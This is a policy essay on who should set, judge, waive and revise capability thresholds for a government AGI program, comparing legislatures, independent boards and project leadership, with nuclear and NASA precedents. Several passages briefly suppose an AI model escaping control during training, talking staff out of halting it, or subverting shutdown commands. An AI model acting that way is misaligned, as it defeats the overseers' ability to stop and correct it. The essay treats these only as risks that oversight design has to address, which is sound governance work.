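# Who should set and revise capability thresholds for a government AGI program

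## What thresholds do in a government AGI program, and which powers have to be assigned

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A government AGI program would be a state-owned or state-directed effort to build it. Such a system could be dangerous well before it enters public use, because a foreign intelligence service might steal it, its developers might misuse it, or it might escape its operators' control during training. One response to that danger is to set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which specified safeguards, a review or a halt becomes mandatory.

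Somebody has to choose these levels, and somebody has to be able to change them if they look wrong once the program is under way. The legislature could do this, or an independent technical body could, meaning an expert board or agency outside the project's chain of command with legal powers over the project's thresholds. The job could also stay with the project leadership, meaning the officials and managers answerable for building the system, up to and including the political head they report to. Or a government could divide the work among them.

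There is no public record of any government running an AGI program under capability thresholds, so the evidence on who should hold these powers comes mostly from AI companies that have written thresholds for their own models, existing AI laws, and older safety regimes such as those for aviation and nuclear power.

### Where the United States stands in December 2026

No US government body is publicly known to be building AGI, and none sets thresholds for building it. Several have orders to study AGI, coordinate policy or buy what companies make.

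In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. There is no public sign that Congress has funded it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites the proposal in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and works out how the government could run such a project with less risk, without taking a position on whether it should. She also notes that the executive branch might be able to start without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets it control the supply of scarce materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defense contracts, although experts dispute how far that would work in practice without Congress or the courts. A program started this way would begin with no thresholds in statute, so the executive would choose them by default.

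Congress has so far asked the Pentagon to plan for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense policy act, directs the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The department's deputy secretary leads it jointly with the country's second-highest military officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and most of the other named seats go to the services' second-ranking officers and to under secretaries. Its members are to forecast the technology's path, study what adversaries might do with AGI, and write a policy for evaluating and adopting systems that approach it. They must report to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and the committee expires at the end of 2027. The section contains no capability threshold, no definition of AGI and no instruction to build it. Basumallik,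 Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, add that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that as of June 30, 2026 no public document indicated whether the Pentagon had set it up.

A neighboring provision, section 1533, comes a little closer. It orders a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, but leaves the performance levels to the department. Assessments are required only for "major" systems, which, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year inside the department and any system still in research and development. An AGI in training would be excluded on both grounds.

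On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI of every kind. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a task force that will coordinate federal AI policy and report to the president and his chief of staff. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. The group also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could in principle lead to thresholds, but nothing published so far contains any. The task force's other work concerns private firms. On December 3, its chairs and six companies agreed on deadlines for hiring outside safety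 auditors and setting up internal controls. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding.

The Pentagon is mainly a customer. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, describes a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". The department has limited capacity to check what it buys. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

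### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for limits on quite different quantities, and much confusion about who should set them starts there.

A compute threshold uses the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", but recommends it as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early.

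A capability threshold concerns what the model can do. The rest of this discussion uses an invented example, in which the threshold is crossed if the model, working alone, breaks into a full-scale replica of a power utility's control network in more than 5% of attempts.

A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

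An alert threshold is set below a capability threshold to warn that the capability threshold is near. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a significant buffer between the abilities that technical staff must report and those that require work to stop. In the utility example, with a capability threshold of 5%, staff might have to report at 1%.

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to set capability thresholds by first deciding how much risk they will accept. A company should then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company then bases its decisions mainly on it.

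The arithmetic is easy to show with made-up numbers. Suppose a government will accept at most one chance in 10,000 per year that someone steals the model and uses it to black out a region. If the thief gets one try, then

yearly risk = chance of theft × chance that the thief attacks × chance that the attack succeeds.

The 5% threshold in the example is based on a 2% chance of theft each year and a 10% chance that the thief attacks. The product of the two is 0.002, so the attack can succeed at most 5% of the time if the yearly risk is to stay within the acceptable 0.0001. If guards and encryption cut the chance of theft to 0.2%, the threshold could rise to 50% at the same risk. If the 2% estimate was too low and the true chance of theft is 20%, the threshold should have been 0.5%.

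Because of that sensitivity, Koessler and colleagues do not want developers to rely on risk estimates alone. They consider such estimates for AI still highly unreliable, and they warn that a hard numerical limit gives developers a reason to produce artificially low ones. They argue that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without dictating them. The argument for stating the acceptable risk anyway is that it makes motivated reasoning harder, since a team that has written down "one in 10,000" before it sees the results cannot quietly decide afterwards that one in 1,000 is acceptable.

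### One gate, step by step

A gate is a point in the program that work cannot pass without a decision. For example, a model that reaches the 5% threshold needs a decision before work on it can continue.

Before training starts, the project records the threshold, the tests, the scores it predicts and how it will respond to each result. This pre-registration is meant to make later changes visible.

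Hastings-Woodhouse proposes combining three triggers for testing: a regular interval such as a quarter, a set increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and the appearance of any ability on a fixed list. When she wrote in September 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. She wants testing to begin during training because theft and loss of control can both happen before a model is finished.

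The testers now run the model on the replica network. The result depends a good deal on elicitation, the effort they make to draw out the model's full ability with suitable tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Someone who stole the model would make that effort too, so a test with too little elicitation understates the danger.

A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task may still have crossed a threshold set at a 5% success rate. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, and testers would need 59 straight failures to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. A gate therefore needs three possible findings: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or testers cannot rule out a crossing. A cautious rule treats the third finding as a crossing, while a permissive rule lets the project continue until someone proves a crossing, which makes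 the same 5% threshold much less protective.

If the model has crossed the threshold, or may have, work stops at the gate and the project has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated next step. Here the project might argue that new security has cut the chance of theft tenfold, and attach the results of attempted break-ins by a hired team. This shifts the burden of proof from the testers, who had to look for danger, to the project, which now has to show that the system is safe enough.

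Someone then decides whether the project may continue, may continue only under restrictions (for instance, with the model confined to one building and a few dozen users), or must halt. A halt need not be final. In the process that Koessler and colleagues describe, the developer adds safety measures and repeats the comparison.

### Five powers

Who sets the thresholds is several questions, because the gate above needed at least five separate powers, and each requires something different from whoever holds it.

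| Power | In the utility example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable risk | One chance in 10,000 per year | A judgment of values, and the standing to make it for the public |
| Turning it into a testable level | A 5% success rate on the replica | A risk model, and estimates of theft and misuse |
| Judging whether a model has crossed it | Reading 20 failures in 20 attempts | Access to the model and skill in testing |
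| Changing the level | Moving 5% to 50% for every later model | New evidence, and a procedure for weighing it |
| Granting a waiver | Letting one model at 8% proceed for 90 days | Authority to answer for an exception |

The first power is the least technical. Koessler and colleagues break it into three decisions: how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty about both. The answer can leave a wide middle band open to argument. In the UK's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to draw such lines, but they have in mind a private company that builds and a state that regulates from outside. In a government program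 the state does both, so giving this power to "the regulator" requires a law that specifies which part of the state that is.

Whoever holds the second power can undo the first, even though the second seems merely technical. In the example, an official who revises the estimated chance of theft from 2% to 0.2% raises the capability threshold tenfold while the acceptable risk stays at one in 10,000. The revision may be sound or wishful, but a legislature that had fixed only the acceptable risk would see no change in the figure it set.

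Whoever judges whether a threshold has been crossed can also change it in effect. An evaluator who accepts 20 failed attempts as proof of safety has loosened the threshold, just as rewriting it would. The same evaluator would normally rule on the safety case too, since both rulings rely on much of the same evidence. Proposals for expert oversight often combine this power with others. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, would give a board binding authority over key project decisions.

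Changing a level, waiving it and making a successful safety case are easy to confuse because all three let a model through the gate. A successful safety case meets the gate's condition for one model. A change replaces the condition for all models from then on. A waiver lets a model pass once without meeting the condition, which stays in force, though ten waivers in a row are effectively a change. The claim "our security is better now" could support any of the three, and the project will naturally prefer whichever has the most sympathetic judge. Upward drift is the loosening of a threshold as systems come near it, for reasons other than new evidence about the danger. A statutory ceiling is a legal limit that no one in the executive branch may raise alone, so it takes part of the power to change thresholds away from everyone inside the program.

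Different bodies can hold these powers, as they already do in defense. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues describe a procedure in which three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it again before the military uses it. Any of them may ask to skip the review for an urgent military need, but only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant that waiver. The department can amend the directive, but must then brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days. The FY2026 act also requires it to notify them of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. The reviewers and the official who grants waivers are separate but work in the same department, and Congress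 may hear of a waiver only after it has taken effect.

Congress divided these powers differently in section 1532 of the same act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Congress wrote the rule itself, banning the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several named countries. The department cannot change that rule, but the Secretary of Defense may waive it case by case for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

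## The case for fixing thresholds in statute

Congress could write a capability threshold for a government AGI program into law, as it did with the DeepSeek ban, and leave the program no power to change it. The main argument for this is that elected legislators have more right to make the choice than the program's officials do. In the utility example, engineers can estimate how likely a blackout is, but whether one chance in 10,000 per year is an acceptable risk to take for AGI depends on how people weigh the harm against the benefits. Those who would lose electricity never agreed to the risk, and if the program is secret they would not know about it. Elections give them at least some influence over the legislators who accept it on their behalf.

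People also disagree about AI in ways that no test can settle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% described themselves as worried about generative AI and 17% as pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. A project director who sets a threshold imposes one side's view on the other, whereas legislators have to debate the threshold and answer for their votes.

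### A rule that is hard to change

A program director can rewrite an internal rule in an afternoon. Changing a federal statute takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and normally the president's signature. Suppose a model scores 8% against a threshold of 5%, one month before a deadline that the president has announced. If the threshold is in statute, the people who would miss the deadline have to persuade Congress that 5% was too strict, instead of deciding that themselves as they could under an internal rule.

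A statute also survives a change of president, which an executive order may not. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to include the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. He could do so without anyone's consent because one president's order does not bind the next. That September, California put the same number into a statute, SB 53, where it still applies. The federal threshold only triggered reports, but a president could just as easily revoke an order whose threshold halts work.

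A legislature can loosen a statutory threshold quickly, but it normally has to do so by a recorded vote on a published text. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, that version prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm. In 2026 the legislature repealed it and passed a replacement built around disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the replacement also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement to January 2027. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and news that a rival was close to AGI might produce similar haste.

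The same slowness is dangerous when a threshold turns out to be too loose. If the 5% in the utility example should be 0.5%, the legislature might leave the looser figure in place for years. A statutory ceiling avoids most of this problem if the law lets officials set a stricter level at any time but lets only Congress loosen the ceiling.

### Cutting off the money

Under the US Constitution, the government can draw money from the Treasury only if a law appropriates it, so Congress can attach conditions to the money it provides. A clause for the utility example might read: "None of the funds made available by this or any other Act may be used to continue training a model that has reached a 5% success rate on the designated test."

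Training requires daily spending on electricity, chips and salaries. Once a model reached 5%, any official who approved the next payment would be breaking the law. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending money that Congress has not provided, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, applies the act to spending that breaks a funding condition. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and agencies must report violations to the president and Congress. The threat of punishment therefore extends to budget officers, who have a smaller stake in the program's deadline than its director does.

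Funding conditions can outlast presidents who dislike them. Since 2011, Congress has used yearly funding bans to keep the government from moving detainees from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. The bans blocked Barack Obama's plan to close the prison, and Congress kept renewing them under his successors. One weakness is that a condition in a yearly spending act normally lapses with that act. But if a program needs new money every year, Congress has a regular chance to restore the condition, usually in a large bill that a president cannot easily veto.

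Enforcement is much less certain. In 2014, the Obama administration sent five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a funding condition required. The GAO found that the Pentagon had violated both the condition and the Antideficiency Act, but nobody faced charges. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the same president as the officials it would have to charge.

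An outsider who wanted to sue would first have to show a concrete personal injury. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court turned away a taxpayer who wanted the CIA's spending made public, and in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) it turned away individual members of Congress who objected to a budget law. A whole chamber of Congress has a better chance. In 2020, a federal appeals court allowed the House to sue over money for a border wall, although the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute had lapsed. In a case about a secret AGI program, the government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

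That leaves mainly the few members of Congress who know about the program. For its most closely held projects, the Pentagon may limit its reports to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Those members cannot discuss what they learn with most of their colleagues, but they can hold up the next year's funding. They would have more leverage if Congress released funds in stages, each after a briefing on the latest test results. Basumallik and colleagues point to a model for this in section 1533 of the FY2026 defense act, which requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of major milestones, and suggest that Congress use such briefings more widely.

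The wording of the condition matters as much as the penalties. The sample clause above takes effect only when someone finds that the model has reached 5%, and the project itself may be running the tests. Congress could instead withhold money for training beyond a given stage until a named body outside the project finds that the model is below 5%, so that a missing or ambiguous result would stop the work.

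An agency can also get around a condition on its funding by using money from elsewhere. In 1984, Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies involved in intelligence from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Staff of the National Security Council kept the rebels supplied with money from foreign governments, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. Their defenders argued that the ban did not cover the council. An AGI program could similarly let a partner company pay for a forbidden training run. To prevent that, Congress would have to ban the training itself, whoever pays for it.

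### What legislatures have fixed so far

No US legislature has written a capability threshold for a government developer. Three states have passed laws on private developers, and two members of Congress have proposed a much stricter federal law.

| Measure | Trigger | Main consequences | Would it bind a federal AGI program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government | No, the reporting duty fell on companies |
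| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations, with further duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; Illinois adds yearly outside audits from 2028 | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed 2026) | Human-level ability across many fields, or the ability to disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison | Unclear |

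Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share one template, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls their threshold definitions "materially identical". SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control.

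These laws state how severe a harm must be but don't set an acceptable probability, since "foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. They also let the companies set the capability thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to change a threshold quietly.

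A federal program would fall outside all three laws. Each excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and under the Constitution a state cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also defines the "person" it regulates through a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", as does a pre-signing version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York also exempts the Empire AI Consortium, a state-backed project that provides computing power to universities. A company that builds AGI under a federal contract might still owe these states a framework for its own models, but it may redact what it publishes to protect national security.

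The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes much closer to a capability threshold in statute. A summary of the bill, also titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a "broad range" of fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" would also qualify. Because the definition includes the word "match", the ban would cover AGI as people usually define it, as well as superhuman systems, and a government program that succeeded in building AGI would be illegal.

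The bill would also outlaw systems with "precursor" traits, which are signs that superintelligence may be near. The sponsors' summary does not list these traits, but says a new cabinet-level agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". Advanced development would pause until that agency had written its rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

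It is doubtful that the ban would cover the government. According to the summary, it applies to any "person or entity", with no mention of federal programs. US courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government unless the context shows otherwise. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court used that presumption to keep a federal agency from challenging patents under a law that lets any "person" do so. "Entity" is broader, but a drafter who wanted to bind the Pentagon would name federal agencies. Enforcement is also a problem. The president can dismiss the head of a cabinet department, so a president who wanted AGI would have power over the agency charged with preventing it.

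### Vague words and precise ones

If a statute defines a capability in general terms, whoever interprets those terms makes the real decision. For example, if a model outperforms most professionals at 80 of 100 kinds of office work, the program's lawyers could argue that it must master the other 20 before it matches people across a "broad range" of tasks. By contrast, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reads the Sanders-Casar bill broadly and argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban.

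General wording is even riskier when the government can interpret it in secret. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Government lawyers and a secret surveillance court interpreted that word to cover the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States. The public learned of this only through a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never allowed it. A secret interpretation of "broad range" could last just as long. US courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024, but that helps only if someone can bring a case.

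Writing a precise threshold into law requires technical knowledge that few legislators have. Even counting the operations used in training is hard. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that drafters of a compute threshold have to answer. Does the total include the computing used to generate synthetic training data? If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, do the lost operations count? If a model above the limit designs a more efficient successor that stays below it, does the law cover the successor? The three state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but their definitions do not mention synthetic data or failed runs.

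Capabilities are harder to define precisely than compute. A statute with the 5% threshold would have to specify the replica network, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and what to conclude from 20 failures in a row. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the dangerous properties of models too "murky and contested" to serve as legal triggers for now. Toner and Fist, who ran expert workshops on AI regulation in 2023, thought it was too early to write required tests into law because there was no agreed set of them. They also warned that precise limits encourage evasion. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller sums. An AI developer could similarly look for creative ways to count its compute.

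Legislators can get expertise by hiring experts or commissioning the work. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but a 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would set up a federal testing program to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". Better data would help Congress choose a threshold, but it would not keep the threshold current as models and tests change.

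### Fixing the risk instead of the test score

Supporters of a statutory threshold can reply that legislators need only fix the acceptable risk, which is the part that calls for a public mandate, and the procedure for turning it into a test score. Specialists would then use that procedure to set the score, and could revise it when the evidence changes.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try out the technical half of this, using the harm definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a benchmark. For each kind of attack, they calculate

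expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and subtract the harm that attackers would cause without AI. With invented numbers, suppose a statute allows at most $100 million a year in added expected damage from attacks on power utilities. Analysts expect 40 attempts a year, each success would cost $1 billion, and none would succeed without the model. The chance of success can then be at most 0.25%. If the analysts know only that there will be between 10 and 100 attempts, the answer lies anywhere from 1% down to 0.1%, and the official who picks a figure in that range has a good deal of power over the threshold.

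The statutory procedure therefore has to cover such choices. Congress could specify who makes the estimates and require them to use the pessimistic end of the range (0.1% in this case) and send the calculation to the defense committees. The law also has to provide for cases in which no defensible estimate exists. Anterola and colleagues found their method workable for cyberattacks, though with large uncertainties, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number. If the statute does not cover such a case, the project can keep training because no limit applies, so a cautious statute would treat the lack of an estimate as a reason to stop.

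Congress would also have to choose who may update the figures. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, but the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change them. The European Union lets its executive, the European Commission, amend the compute threshold in the AI Act.

Congress has written a risk figure into law before. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must set further standards for a category of industrial polluters if existing standards leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. The agency later found that some chemical plants exposed people to risks of up to 100 in a million but decided to keep the existing standards. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2008, ruling that the figure triggered a review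 but did not require the agency to bring the risk below it. A statute for an AGI program would have to state explicitly that work stops when the risk exceeds the figure.

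## The case for an independent technical body

Even if Congress sets the acceptable risk, someone still has to estimate the chance of theft, design the test and decide how to interpret 20 failures in a row. Supporters of an independent technical body would give that work to experts who can read the test logs themselves and who lose nothing if the program finishes late.

Suppose a model scores 8% on a test with a threshold of 5%, one month before the president's deadline. The project director has promised to meet that deadline and may sincerely believe the test was unfair. But the director would have put much less effort into finding flaws in the test if the model had scored 3%. Outside experts have made no such promise, so they have less reason to treat a bad result differently from a good one.

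An independent technical body can also act faster than Congress. Five experts with security clearances could meet the day after a worrying result. If new evidence showed that the threshold should be 0.5%, they could change it that week, and they could loosen it just as quickly if it proved too strict.

An independent body's approval would mean more than the project's own. A project under pressure to finish might call its model safe whether or not it was, so Congress would learn little from its assurance. Credibility could also matter abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse plans for a case in which an oversight board finds a catastrophic risk credible and the United States pauses, tells China and seeks a treaty. Chinese officials might still suspect a trick, so she wants the US to offer evidence they can verify. But they would find it harder to dismiss a finding from a board with a record of saying no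 to its own government.

### The Hastings-Woodhouse board

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most developed version of this idea, a board that Congress would create by statute, with civilian leadership and technical experts as full voting members. She contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered how to use the bomb. Her board would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors.

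The board would mainly decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of compute, and whether it may use a finished model internally for specified kinds of research. It would avoid strategic decisions as far as possible. For example, it could stop a training run but not decide how to negotiate with China during the pause.

Each model would have to pass a checkpoint before pre-training (the first stage, in which it learns from vast amounts of data), post-training (which refines it), internal use, and any expansion of its access to systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, and the model could go forward only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If the team could not make the case, even because the science was not yet good enough, the project would have to wait. She expects such delays because she doubts anyone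 will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models by the time the project can train them.

In an emergency, anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated contact. The contact would have no dealings with the model, so it could not talk them out of stopping the run. Staff might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's risk and compliance teams, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could lift a halt that had not been resolved at a lower level.

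A simple majority would be enough for decisions that seem less risky and easier to reverse, such as approving a new evaluation technique or changing what staff must report. This is a weak point in the design, because a new test that gives the model fewer tools might lower its score from 8% to 3%, and a bare majority would then have opened a gate that is supposed to need a supermajority.

The board would also set the acceptable risk. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the US standard for reactor designs, which limits large core meltdowns to less than one in 10,000 years. She suggests that the board might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of a dangerous concentration of power. She also cites a 1983 National Research Council report, which warned that risk estimates can become distorted when they are mixed with decisions about what to do. She therefore proposes a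 separate team that only estimates risk. This protects the estimates, but appointed experts, rather than elected legislators, would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Congress could make that decision itself and leave the board its other responsibilities.

### Three precedents

Her proposal takes its appointment rules from one nuclear watchdog and most of its powers from another. NASA is a third precedent, and is closer to an AGI program in one respect because the agency was overseeing its own flagship project.

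| Body | What it oversees | Main power | If the builder disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites | Makes recommendations | The energy secretary must answer, but may refuse |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mainly civilian reactors and radioactive materials | Writes binding rules and grants licenses | The builder can sue, but cannot operate without a license |
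| Technical authority proposed after the Columbia accident | The space shuttle | Owns the technical requirements and all waivers | The shuttle program must meet the requirement |
| Technical authority that NASA now has | NASA's programs | Must agree to technical waivers and safety risks | The NASA administrator can settle the dispute |

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees about 100 facilities where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The president appoints up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. According to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*, the energy secretary has 45 days to respond to a published recommendation and may reject it. *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety* (Leone, 2019) reports one such rejection. The board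 had sought better protection for workers against fires and explosions at plants that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons.

The secretary has to give public reasons for a refusal and send any final refusal to Congress, which somewhat discourages refusals. In a secret AGI program, the public would hear neither the recommendation nor the refusal, so this deterrent would mostly disappear.

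The DNFSB has also struggled to get information. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), Congress strengthened the board's right to facilities, staff and information in 2019 from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". Yet Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* that the board's chair complained to Congress last summer that it could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. The board can protest, but the work continues in the meantime. If the project needed the board's approval, the board could withhold it until the documents arrived.

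The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has that kind of power over commercial reactors. Congress decided to create it in 1974 because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the NRC perhaps the closest analogy to the board she proposes. The NRC delegates many decisions to its staff of almost 3,000, but she thinks an AGI board could decide the main questions itself because most of the danger would come from one project's largest model.

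But Congress gave the NRC power mainly over private companies. For the government's own weapons plants, it created a board that can only make recommendations. A president gives up far more by letting an outside body stop a weapons program than by letting one close a utility's reactor. An AGI program would resemble the weapons plants, so Congress would have to break with its usual practice to create the board that Hastings-Woodhouse wants.

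Congress has at least once made a federal department ask an independent body for permission. A 1982 law requires the Energy Department to get a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a permanent store of nuclear waste. The department applied in 2008 to build one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration then abandoned the project, and the NRC stopped its review until a federal appeals court ordered it to resume in 2013. But the administration wanted to stop the project, and no one has tested what would happen if the NRC refused a license for one that a president badly wanted.

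### What NASA did after Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but the accident investigation board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images. As shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. NASA had also granted more than 3,200 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

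The investigators did not think stricter requirements alone would solve this, because the managers who had to meet the launch schedule could also waive them. They recommended an independent technical authority, responsible for the requirements "and all waivers to them". It would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

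An AGI program could copy this closely. In the utility example, the authority would control the 5% threshold, decide whether a strange test result mattered, and be the only body that could let the model at 8% proceed for 90 days. The project's managers would still build the model and choose how to meet the threshold.

NASA adopted part of the plan. By early 2005, it had given the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers outside the shuttle program's chain of command. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency shifted the authority to the engineering leaders of its field centers. Under the rules that followed, program managers need a technical authority's agreement to waive a technical requirement or accept a safety risk. The authority also kept its separate funding. But the technical authorities work for NASA, and a dispute can go up to the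 administrator, who is also responsible for the program's schedule.

The chief engineer and the head of safety tested the arrangement in June 2006, when both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would leave less time for the flights needed to finish the station. The two officials recorded their objections but did not try to block the flight, because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery returned safely in July.

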